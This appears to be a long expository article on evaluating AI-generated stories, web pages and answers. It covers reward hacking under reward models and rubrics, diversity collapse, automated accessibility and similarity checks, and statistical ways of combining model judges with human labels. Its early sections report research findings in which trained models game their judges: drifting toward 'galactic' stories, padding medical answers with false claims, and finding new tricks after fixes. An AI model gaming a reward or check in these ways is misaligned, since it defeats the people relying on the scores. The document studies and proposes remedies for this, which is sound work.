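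The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The stories themselves are stronger evidence than this four-point drop, which might reflect only a difference in taste between two models. By the end, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also mentioned the Reddit forum in its private reasoning in 59% of cases, up from 1% at the start.

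The researchers had similar results with a model that plays a counsellor, even though its reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. After optimisation, about 60% of its replies started with "Okay". A single reply that starts this way is harmless, and a judge that scores replies one at a time has no basis for marking it down.

### Training against rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether written criteria are a safer target than a reward model, using open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and a model judge marked each criterion as met or not met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but were not used in training.

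The judging went wrong first. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the three checkers' scores levelled off. In medicine, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met early in training, and 65% by the end. The judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something merely implied as stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

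A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer such errors, with no upward trend. But the rubrics were also flawed. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

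Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the criteria explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% was for accuracy or leaving things out. The trained model could therefore gain points by adding more, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. Still, a rubric for stories could easily have the same fault, because it is easier to ask for a twist and some sensory detail than to list the ways a story can be tedious.

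Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on certain dimensions of quality fell systematically as the total score rose.

These experiments show where a second automatic judge stopped agreeing with the first, but not where human preference stopped rising, because none of them had people judge the outputs as training went on. The human evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run.

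### Loss of variety

Optimisation can also make outputs more alike, and scoring them one at a time will not reveal this similarity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output may deserve its high score even when they are all nearly the same. For example, a hundred landing pages with the same dark photograph could each get full marks for design.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar the answers of finished models are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers using a program that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models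 wrote that time is a river. Switching to another model may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

The study may exaggerate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that it has no human baseline, so nobody knows how similar 50 people's answers would be. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and 20% to 32% of pairs that express different ideas still have a similarity score above 0.8. But the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In the critics' test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers about time mentioned a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics.

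Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. Reward models and model judges tracked the average ratings less well for answers of similar quality, and for answers on which people disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since small differences between averages are mostly noise. But the drop still matters for training, because if people like two answers equally and a reward model scores one slightly higher, training will push the generator towards that one until the other disappears.

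### Where the sameness comes from

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who label the data. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, a reward model will learn to reward typical text:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

The probability is the one that a raw language model, before any training as an assistant, gives the text. A positive α means that raters favour typical text even when its quality is no higher. Standard training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the raw model. For texts of equal quality, the result is

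new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the raw model has the two sisters reconcile in 60% of its stories and leaves one holding a box in the other 40%, and the endings are equally good. The trained model will write the reconciliation 69% of the time if γ is 2, and 88% of the time if γ is 5. This would happen even if the reward model copied the raters perfectly.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer got a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which raw model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers can differ in other ways, and the more typical one may have been clearer. The estimates also use the average probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a whole story.

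Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness starts earlier, when a raw model learns to predict text. They compared copies of four models from successive stages of training. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, when a model learns from example conversations, and training on preferences made them only slightly more similar. Raw models also converged when the prompt made them sound like an assistant. After the words "Sure! Happy to help", a raw Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors.

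The researchers then tried to change which metaphors a raw model used most often by adding one metaphor on each topic to its example conversations. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, it appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and such odd comparisons affected the answers only after five to seven repetitions.

The two accounts are compatible, since the formula makes the raw model's likeliest outputs even likelier. But if most of the sameness exists before preference training, raters' taste for the familiar can explain only the rest. Fortier and colleagues tested just five metaphor topics in their controlled experiments and did not examine the raw models' training text. That text may include conversations with earlier chatbots, in which case a raw model that sounds like an assistant may be imitating models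 that people's preferences had already shaped. Neither account explains the galactic stories, which appeared during training against one particular judge.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for five answers and the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of stories at 2.74 with ordinary prompts and 3.06 with the new one. For jokes the ratings were 1.83 and 3.01, but asking for five jokes at once without probabilities reached 2.93. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for many answers at once also did about as well as asking for probabilities, or better.

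### Remedies and the evidence for them

Using several judges helps insofar as they make different mistakes. In the example with equal variances, averaging three judges with independent errors would raise the real share of the gain from 50% to 75%. If half of each judge's error variance came from a bias that all three shared, the share would be only 60%, and adding more judges with the same bias would never raise it above 67%. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors are common, because their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

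Fresh human labels address a different problem, the generator's drift away from the work its judge learned from. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final quality, so each doubling of k would add the same amount. They derived this prediction from their formula and did not test it.

Correcting a reward model's known faults is not enough to prevent models from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling data to teach the reward model to stop rewarding known tricks. A model trained against the new version found other tricks, and the quality of its output again rose and then fell. The two reward models were almost equally accurate in ordinary tests (78.5% and 78.6%), so those tests did not reveal the problem. However, the new pairs came from automatic verdicts,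 so the experiment provides little evidence about what fresh human judgements would achieve.

Penalties written during training worked better. Every five steps, a large model read 32 recent outputs with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model then checked every new output for those habits and deducted half a point for each one it found. The stories' EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without penalties. In counselling, the model that wrote the penalties also graded the outcome, which could have biased the result in the method's favour, but a second judge, Kimi-K3, found a similar advantage. The method can respond to a habit only after it has appeared, so replies starting with "Okay" spread as they had before until a penalty was written for them.

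Developers can also change how they use a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that a single template can't satisfy them every time. It cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, so it would not by itself have stopped the medical answers from becoming long-winded. Xia and colleagues compare outputs separately on each dimension, and report more stable improvement in chat, science and medicine. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

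A developer can protect variety by subtracting points from an output that resembles the others in its batch. *PRISM* (2026) describes recent training methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer differently for each of several markers in its prompt. But a similarity score is itself an automatic judge, and a generator could avoid the penalty by telling the same story in strange wording.

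Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, but the developer needs to know when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the judge's score was still rising at the end, long after the three checkers' scores had peaked. The researchers found a signal that can be measured from the trained model itself, without the checkers. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. That likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the checkers' scores in all four main runs. But it measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

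A developer could save a copy of the generator at intervals, show human raters blind pairs of outputs from the newest copy and an earlier one, and stop optimising when the raters no longer prefer the newest. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 independent comparisons to reliably detect a preference of 60 to 40, and about 800 for 55 to 45. A developer could afford that many for a few checks, but not for every step.

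The final judge should have no part in the training and should not rely on the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' three checkers were independent of the training, yet when they used the rubric, they approved of the worse answers. A final judge also loses its independence if the developer consults it too often. Using its verdicts to choose the best of 20 saved copies of the model is best-of-n sampling again, and part of the winner's lead will come from the judge's errors. Testing the chosen copy on new prompts, with new raters, gives a fairer estimate of how good it is.

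## Checks that can run before a person looks

Human judges are too expensive to spend on pages that do not load or stories twice the permitted length. Pre-screening removes or flags such outputs with automatic checks and model judges before a person sees them. For a developer with 20 candidate landing pages for the bicycle repair shop, or 20 drafts of the story about the sisters, it could have four stages:

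| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What happens to a weak candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | The finished page or story | A pass, fail or number for each property | The generator repairs it |
| Questions from the brief | The candidate and a list of yes/no questions | An answer to each, with a quotation or screenshot as evidence | The generator repairs it, or a person decides if the evidence is unclear |
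| Similarity | All the candidates and a collection of typical AI work | Similarity scores and groups of near-duplicates | One candidate from each group goes forward |
| Suspected faults | The remaining candidates | A list of possible faults and where they are | Nothing, because the list is only for the human judge |

### Fixed checks

A program can load the page, press the booking button and count the story's words. It can also follow every link, search the page for required text such as the shop's address, and check the story for runs of, say, ten words that also appear in a collection of published fiction.

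Work that fails a check is often easy to repair, so discarding it can be wasteful. In *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), 15 AI models designed 2,400 pages. Sixteen caused an error when a browser first opened them, and all 16 worked after the models saw the error message and tried again.

Fixed checks can also reject good work because of its formatting. The tests in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) remove the symbols that models use for bold type and headings, because these interfere with checks on individual characters. The tests also require each answer to appear between two markers. Most models complied at least 90% of the time, but Gemini Pro complied only 47% of the time, so a program that read only the text between the markers would have missed about half of Gemini Pro's answers. A search for copied passages can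 flag a stock phrase, and it misses paraphrases and anything copied from a text outside its collection.

### A worked example: colour contrast

One common fixed check measures whether text stands out enough from its background to be readable. It belongs to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the guidelines, and W3C's *Technique G18* gives the calculation:

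1. Divide the colour's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255.
2. Convert each result, c, to a linear scale with ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. (Very dark values, up to 0.04045, are divided by 12.92 instead.)
3. Combine the three into a relative luminance, L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.
4. Calculate the contrast ratio, (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one.

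Suppose the booking button has white text on a grey background, #777777. The grey's red, green and blue values are all 119, and 119 / 255 is 0.4667, which step 2 converts to 0.1845. Since the three values are equal, the grey's luminance is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48.

Normal-sized text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, testers should not round the result, so the button fails. The next darker grey, #767676, has a luminance of 0.1812 and passes with a ratio of 4.54, though hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart.

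The threshold comes from older standards that set a minimum of 3 for people with ordinary vision. W3C multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for the loss of contrast sensitivity that typically accompanies 20/40 vision, which is common at around age 80. The cut-off therefore depends partly on whom W3C decided a page should serve, but once it was set, a program could apply it identically to every page.

The check doesn't measure whether either grey looks good. Black text on white gets the maximum score of 21 whether the page is beautiful or ugly. The check is also an incomplete test of legibility, because browsers smooth the edges of letters, which can make a thin font look much fainter than its specified colour. In version B of the landing page, the text is over a photograph, so it has no single background colour to test against. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses*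 (2025) lists text over images among the cases that automated tests miss.

### How many accessibility problems tools find

Estimates of how much automated accessibility tests can find range from about a sixth to more than half, largely because they count different things. The highest comes from *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* by Deque, a company that sells testing tools. Deque analysed 294,958 faults from first-time audits of over 13,000 pages, and its automated tests found 57% of them. But these faults fell under only 16 of the 50 WCAG criteria. Low contrast accounted for 30% of the faults, and the tests found 83% of those. Without contrast, the share found automatically drops to 46%. The tests found none of the 9,553 faults in focus order, the order in which the keyboard moves through a page.

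Counting criteria instead of faults gives a much lower figure. The University of Skövde's *Hundreds of thousands are excluded from public authorities' websites* (2025) describes a study in which automated tools tested only a sixth of the guidelines on average. Thomas Fischer, one of the researchers, says, "Things that can be described in numbers usually work well." The tools almost entirely missed unclear language and illogical structure.

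Researchers can plant faults themselves instead of relying on audits. For *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with 143 faults and ran ten tools on it. The best tool found 41% and the worst 17%, and all ten missed the same 29%. Those tools are old, but *Flow-A11y* (2026) still reports that rule-based scanners reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real failures. In *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!* (2025), the accessibility consultant Adrian Roselli reports a larger gap, having found almost seven and a half times as many faults by manual review as the best tool did.

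A page that passes an automated test may therefore still have many faults. A failure can be much more informative than a pass, depending on the tool. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 rule-based tools on deliberately difficult cases. On average, 36% of the faults the tools reported were not real, and only one tool, axe, made no false reports.

### Questions drawn from the brief

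The next stage checks requirements that need a reader but still have a right answer, such as making clear that the father is dead. A model can turn these into yes/no questions, and a model judge can then answer them for every candidate. One of Rusia and colleagues' briefs is for a mortgage application page for a $420,000 house with an $84,000 down payment. Its criteria include whether the page shows those exact amounts and whether any loan amount shown is $336,000, the difference between them.

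*QUIET* (2026), a test of AI story writing, argues that checking a story against a specific question is closer to reading comprehension than to literary review. A model can reasonably judge whether a passage explains why a character's brain is abnormal, but not how good the "character development" is.

Requiring evidence makes the answers easier to check and can make them more accurate. Zhong and colleagues started with an existing model-based accessibility checker, which found 31% of the real faults in their test cases. Adding more specific questions raised this to 64%. They then gave the model tools to operate the page and collect evidence, such as a greyscale image that shows whether a chart still makes sense without colour. The full system found 76% of the faults, and 9% of its reports were false, compared with 39% for the original checker.

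On 197 elements from real websites, the new system found 79% of the faults that experts had identified, and 93% of its reports were correct. The best earlier model-based checker found 44% of the faults. The new system still missed about half of the faults involving keyboard use or feedback to the user, so a model can be unreliable on some kinds of fault even when it gets narrow questions and good evidence.

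The questions may be wrong. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model extracted requirements from story briefs, and a manual check of 36 tasks found a systematic error in the extraction. One bad question can cause a model to reject all 20 drafts for the same false reason. A person should therefore read the list of questions before anyone uses it, which takes little time because the same list serves every draft. Splitting two-part requirements into separate questions also helps, since Mahmoud and colleagues' judge often gave full credit when only half of such a requirement was met.

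### Similarity to other candidates

Twenty pages can all meet the brief and be nearly the same page. Rusia and colleagues tested for this with 80 design tasks, such as an account settings page. Each task had two briefs with the same goal but for different kinds of business, which made 160 briefs in total. They measured three things:

| | 15 AI models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Brief's criteria met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |
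| Originality (difference from other models' pages for the same brief) | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Range (difference between the pages for a task's two briefs) | 0.581 | 0.902 |

The last two measures range from 0, for identical pages, to 1. Nearly all the AI pages followed the brief, and the best model slightly outperformed the human designers, but the models' pages were much more alike than the designers' pages. Grading each page separately would not have revealed this similarity.

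The two diversity measures also detect different kinds of repetition. GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of the 15 models (0.646) but the lowest range (0.472), so it has a style of its own but uses it for almost everything. A developer who compared its pages only with other models' work would miss this repetition.

The human and model figures are not perfectly comparable, because several designers made the human pages. The two human pages for a task may be by different people, whereas each model's range comes from comparing pages made by that same model. This could explain part of the gap between 0.581 and 0.902. The researchers also did not ask the models for variety. All of the researchers work for Kombai, which makes AI design tools and has an interest in showing that general-purpose models produce repetitive designs.

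A good similarity score has to ignore superficial changes. Two pages may have different text and icons but the same layout, and ordinary image comparisons barely distinguish such changes from a new layout. Rusia and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. A program divides each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and takes a picture of each.
2. Two image models, UIClip and one from Google, convert each picture into a list of numbers. An extra layer, trained on pictures from before and after known edits, makes these numbers respond more to structural changes than to new wording, spacing or colours.
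3. The program pairs up the segments of the two pages, leaving a segment unpaired if nothing on the other page is similar enough.
4. Each segment gets a weight, which is higher if it is large and visible without scrolling. The structural similarity is the sum, over all pairs, of the smaller weight times the pair's similarity, divided by the larger page's total weight.
5. The final score is 0.9 × structural similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity. Subtracting it from 1 gives the difference between the pages.

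Suppose the segments of each bicycle shop page have a total weight of 1. The two headers weigh 0.2 each and have a similarity of 0.9. Page A's panel of prices weighs 0.5, page B's large photograph weighs 0.8, and their similarity is 0.5 because both contain a booking button. Page A's opening hours have no counterpart. The structural similarity is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.43. If the colour similarity is 0.2, the final score is 0.41 and the difference is 0.59, which is about the average difference between two AI models' pages.

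A model judge, Grok 4.6, agreed with people more often than the segment method did. Three reviewers looked at 100 cases and chose which of two pairs of pages was more alike. Grok 4.6 matched their combined choice in 69 of the 78 cases it answered (88.5%), and the segment method matched it in 66 of 80 (82.5%). Two reviewers matched each other 85.0% of the time. The judge's lead is small given so few cases.

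Rusia and colleagues still rejected the judge, because its scores did not respond consistently to changes. They edited pages in three steps, each moving a page closer to a second design or further from its original. A good score should rise or fall accordingly at every step. The segment method passed all 18 tests, while Grok failed three, giving scores that stayed the same or moved the wrong way. The comparison favours the segment method, because the researchers had used the same tests to choose its settings. But the segment method also did well on 100 new pairs. In 85% of comparisons between a pair that people called distinct and one they did not, it gave the distinct pair the higher difference score.

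The developer can use such scores to group the 20 candidates and send one page from each group to the human judge. Adding a collection of typical AI pages to the comparison would reveal a candidate that differs from the other 19 but is still generic. The same approach works for stories if the program compares meanings, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that such programs often give high similarity scores to texts that express different ideas.

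Similarity scores are most useful for comparing candidates that have already passed the questions from the brief, because an unusual design isn't necessarily a good one. Rusia and colleagues later tested 18 more models, and Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the briefs' criteria. Its pages may have been unusual partly because they didn't meet the briefs.

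### A list of suspected faults

A model can also look for faults that nobody thought to ask about, such as a story that changes tense halfway through, but open-ended searches are much less reliable than specific questions. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can operate a web browser could find 121 accessibility faults that human reviewers had confirmed. One category was focus, which includes whether a page visibly marks the element that the keyboard has selected. GPT-5.5 reported 81% of the focus faults when the prompt named both the element and the check, 31% when the prompt named only the check, and 10% when it named only the general category.

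The models were even worse at listing every affected element. Even when the prompt named the check, no model's list included more than 17% of the elements with focus faults, and at least 83% of the items on each model's lists were wrong. The models did better on links, where the model with the best lists found 61% of the affected elements and 64% of the items it listed were correct. But a developer who rejected every candidate with a suspected fault would wrongly reject many of them, so the list should only be an aid to the human judge.

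An automated check can also have too much influence on the person who judges after it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help on the items the model had got wrong. Evidence without a verdict did not have this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people examining tissue samples moved their estimates towards an AI's advice, and did so more under time pressure. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that showing experts the AI's proposal first leads to rubber-stamping, but adds that experts working without support get tired and miss details.

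A reasonable compromise is for the judge to record a verdict before opening the list, then revise the verdict if necessary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this technique, called cognitive forcing. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) recommends such methods because earlier research found that they reduce over-reliance on AI. The list should point to specific places ("the second paragraph says the garage is empty, but the fourth describes the boxes in it") and give no score.

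### Discarding drafts on taste

None of these stages discards a draft because a model thinks it is dull. A developer with 20 stories might want to go further and show people only the model's favourites. Suppose that one draft really is the best, and that the model ranks it correctly against each of the other 19 with probability 0.75. This is slightly better than the 73% that the best off-the-shelf judge achieved on LitBench's pairs of stories. The best draft's rank is 1 plus the number of drafts that the model wrongly places above it, so on average it is

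expected rank = 1 + 19 × 0.25 = 5.75

With 90% accuracy, the best draft's expected rank would be 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9. Even with that better judge, a developer who kept only the top-ranked draft would often discard the best one.

How many drafts the developer should keep depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors in the 19 comparisons were independent, the 75% judge would put the best draft in the top five 47% of the time and in the top ten 99% of the time, so discarding half of the drafts would be fairly safe. If the errors were strongly correlated, the judge might rank the best draft first in three quarters of cases and last in the rest, perhaps because it penalizes unresolved endings. The average rank would still be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75, but discarding just the lowest-ranked draft would lose the best one a quarter of the time.

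Errors of taste are probably somewhere between these extremes, since a feature that a judge is biased against counts against a story in every comparison. Unusual stories are most at risk, and they may be the ones the developer most wants to find. A person can read all the drafts if there are only 20 short ones. Some automatic ranking may be unavoidable with thousands, but a person can still read a random sample of the rejected drafts to see what the ranking misses.

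### A first filter for research proposals

Models have similar trouble deciding which research proposals deserve further attention. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The models judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, which is a question of method more than taste. The benchmark includes only proposals from papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about soundness.

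| | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. This mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Before filtering, 58% of the proposals were sound. At these average rates, 63% of approved proposals would be sound with the standard prompt and 72% with the strict one, but the strict prompt would also reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

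The reviewers who supplied the labels had seen the full papers, including the results, so some weaknesses may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labelled weak. But when Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model could therefore flag severe mismatches, leaving people to judge subtler weaknesses. Newer, stronger models may do better.

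Models may also be better at comparing research than at approving it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of them. It agreed with individual experts' judgements 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

### When to delegate a question

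A developer can leave a question to a program or model if people agree on the answer, the developer has tested the check against their answers, and a wrong rejection does little harm or is easy to notice.

To find out whether people agree, two people can answer the question separately for a few dozen candidates. They will probably agree on whether a page gives the price of a puncture repair, but much less on whether it looks distinctive. Similarly, the professionals in the study by Hopkins and colleagues agreed more about whether a design followed its prompt than about its appeal.

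The pages used to test a check have to include enough failures. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, two checkers can agree almost all the time and still have a kappa near zero. If 95 of 100 pages state the price, a check that passes every page agrees with people 95% of the time but misses all five failures. The developer can create more failures by deleting the price from good pages, much as the Government Digital Service planted faults in its test page.

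A wrong rejection is easy to correct if the generator can repair or replace the candidate in a few minutes, and people can find wrong rejections by regularly reviewing a sample of the rejected work. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a person reads 30 randomly chosen rejects and finds none worth keeping, up to about 10% of all rejects could still be good (with 95% confidence). Under these conditions, a program can send back a story for exceeding 300 words, and a model can send one back if no reader could tell that the father is dead. Neither should reject a story because one sister is still holding a box at the end.

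## Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

A person can read 20 drafts of a story, but comparing two versions of a story generator may take thousands. Suppose that a model judge compares 10,000 pairs of stories, each with one story by the old version and one by the new, and picks the new story in 60% of them. The developer can afford only 200 human labels, so readers compare another 200 pairs, with one reader for each pair. The judge compares those 200 too:

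| | Judge picks the new story | Judge picks the old story |
|---|---|---|
| Reader picks the new story | 92 | 18 |
| Reader picks the old story | 32 | 58 |

The readers preferred the new story in 55% of these pairs and the judge in 62%, and the judge agreed with the readers on 75%. The readers' choices alone give a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 62% for the new version's true win rate, so it may be no better than the old one. The judge's 10,000 verdicts give a much narrower interval, 59% to 61%, but it reflects only chance variation in which stories the judge saw. It doesn't correct for the judge's bias, which on the labelled pairs was 7 percentage points in favour of the new version.

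### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine the two sets of verdicts by using the labelled items to measure the judge's bias:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average difference (human − judge) on the labelled items

For the stories, this gives 0.60 + (0.55 − 0.62) = 0.53. The method produces a confidence interval that is valid however bad the judge is. But the method requires both sets of items to be random samples from the same population, or a correction for how they differ. If the readers compared only the shortest stories, the judge's bias on those might not match its bias on the rest.

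Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on scientific data such as galaxy images and satellite pictures of the Amazon. Whenever they treated the predictions as real measurements, the interval missed the true value. The corrected intervals were valid and required fewer labels, but the size of the reduction varied. They needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and 764 measurements instead of 900 for a similar test about gene expression.

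The variance of the estimate shows where the saving comes from. With N unlabelled and n labelled items, it is

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

For the stories, this is 0.24 / 10,000 + 0.245 / 200, or about 0.00125. The readers' labels alone have a variance of 0.2475 / 200, or 0.00124, so the 10,000 extra verdicts do not reduce the variance. The judge is right too rarely, so subtracting its verdicts adds as much noise as it removes.

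A weighted version, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, avoids this problem. It gives the corrected estimate a weight of λ and the plain human average a weight of 1 − λ. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

Here λ is about 0.5, the estimate is 54%, and the interval runs from 48% to 60%. This estimate is as precise as one from about 262 human labels, but it still does not show that the new version is better.

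### How many labels a judge is worth

If the number of model verdicts is unlimited and the weighting is optimal, n human labels are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth about 267, and 0.7 makes them worth about 392. More model verdicts cannot raise the total above this limit. In the story example, ρ is 0.49 and the limit is 264, so the first 10,000 verdicts have already provided nearly all the benefit.

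When people and the judge each choose either side half of the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. This makes it possible to estimate what the judges in earlier tests would be worth:

| Judge and test | Agreement | ρ | Most that 200 labels could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on designers' choices of phone screens | 57.7% | 0.15 | 205 |
| Best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench | 73% | 0.46 | 254 |
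| Best reward model on LitBench | 78% | 0.56 | 291 |

Disagreement among people limits how many human labels any model judge can replace. The designers' alpha of 0.25 means that only about a quarter of the variation in their verdicts came from the screens, and the rest depended on which designer was judging. A model that is given only the screens can't predict that remainder, so ρ² cannot exceed about 0.25. With one designer per pair, combining 200 human labels with even a perfect model judge could therefore give no more precision than about 267 human labels alone.

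*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan a study. To match the precision of a given number of human reviews, a developer needs at least (1 − ρ²) times that many human reviews, however many model ratings are added. If ρ² is 0.7, then 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings can replace 200 human reviews. But a ρ² of 0.7 corresponds to about 92% agreement on evenly split choices, far above what model judges achieve on creative work. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the developer would still need at least 150 human reviews.

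Researchers often collect human ratings to check that a model judge agrees with people, then leave those ratings out of the main analysis. Kim objects because the human ratings are the evidence researchers want. Including them requires no further data collection and lets the researcher correct the judge's average.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

Dorner and colleagues proved a stricter limit for new models that may be better than any available judge. Their theorem assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge's grading accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy on the questions. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. No other unbiased way of combining the verdicts can do better, unless it uses more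 information about the individual questions.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its mistakes can easily obscure the model's. If the judge misses five of the model's ten wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge. Even if it catches all ten wrong answers and its only mistakes are rejecting ten right ones, ρ² is only 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8.

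The researchers then calculated the largest possible saving on real tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem therefore gives a best case rather than a typical result. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' choices as the standard, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 for one moderately weaker model.

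The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, when a strong model judges a weak one, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. It also doesn't apply to most comparisons between similar generators. In the story example, the new version "succeeds" in about 55% of pairs, while the judge agrees with readers on 75%, so the theorem's main assumption is false. A saving of more than half is possible in principle, but on evenly split choices it requires a judge that agrees with people more than 85% of the time. For subjective work, disagreement among people usually restricts the saving more than the theorem's limit does.

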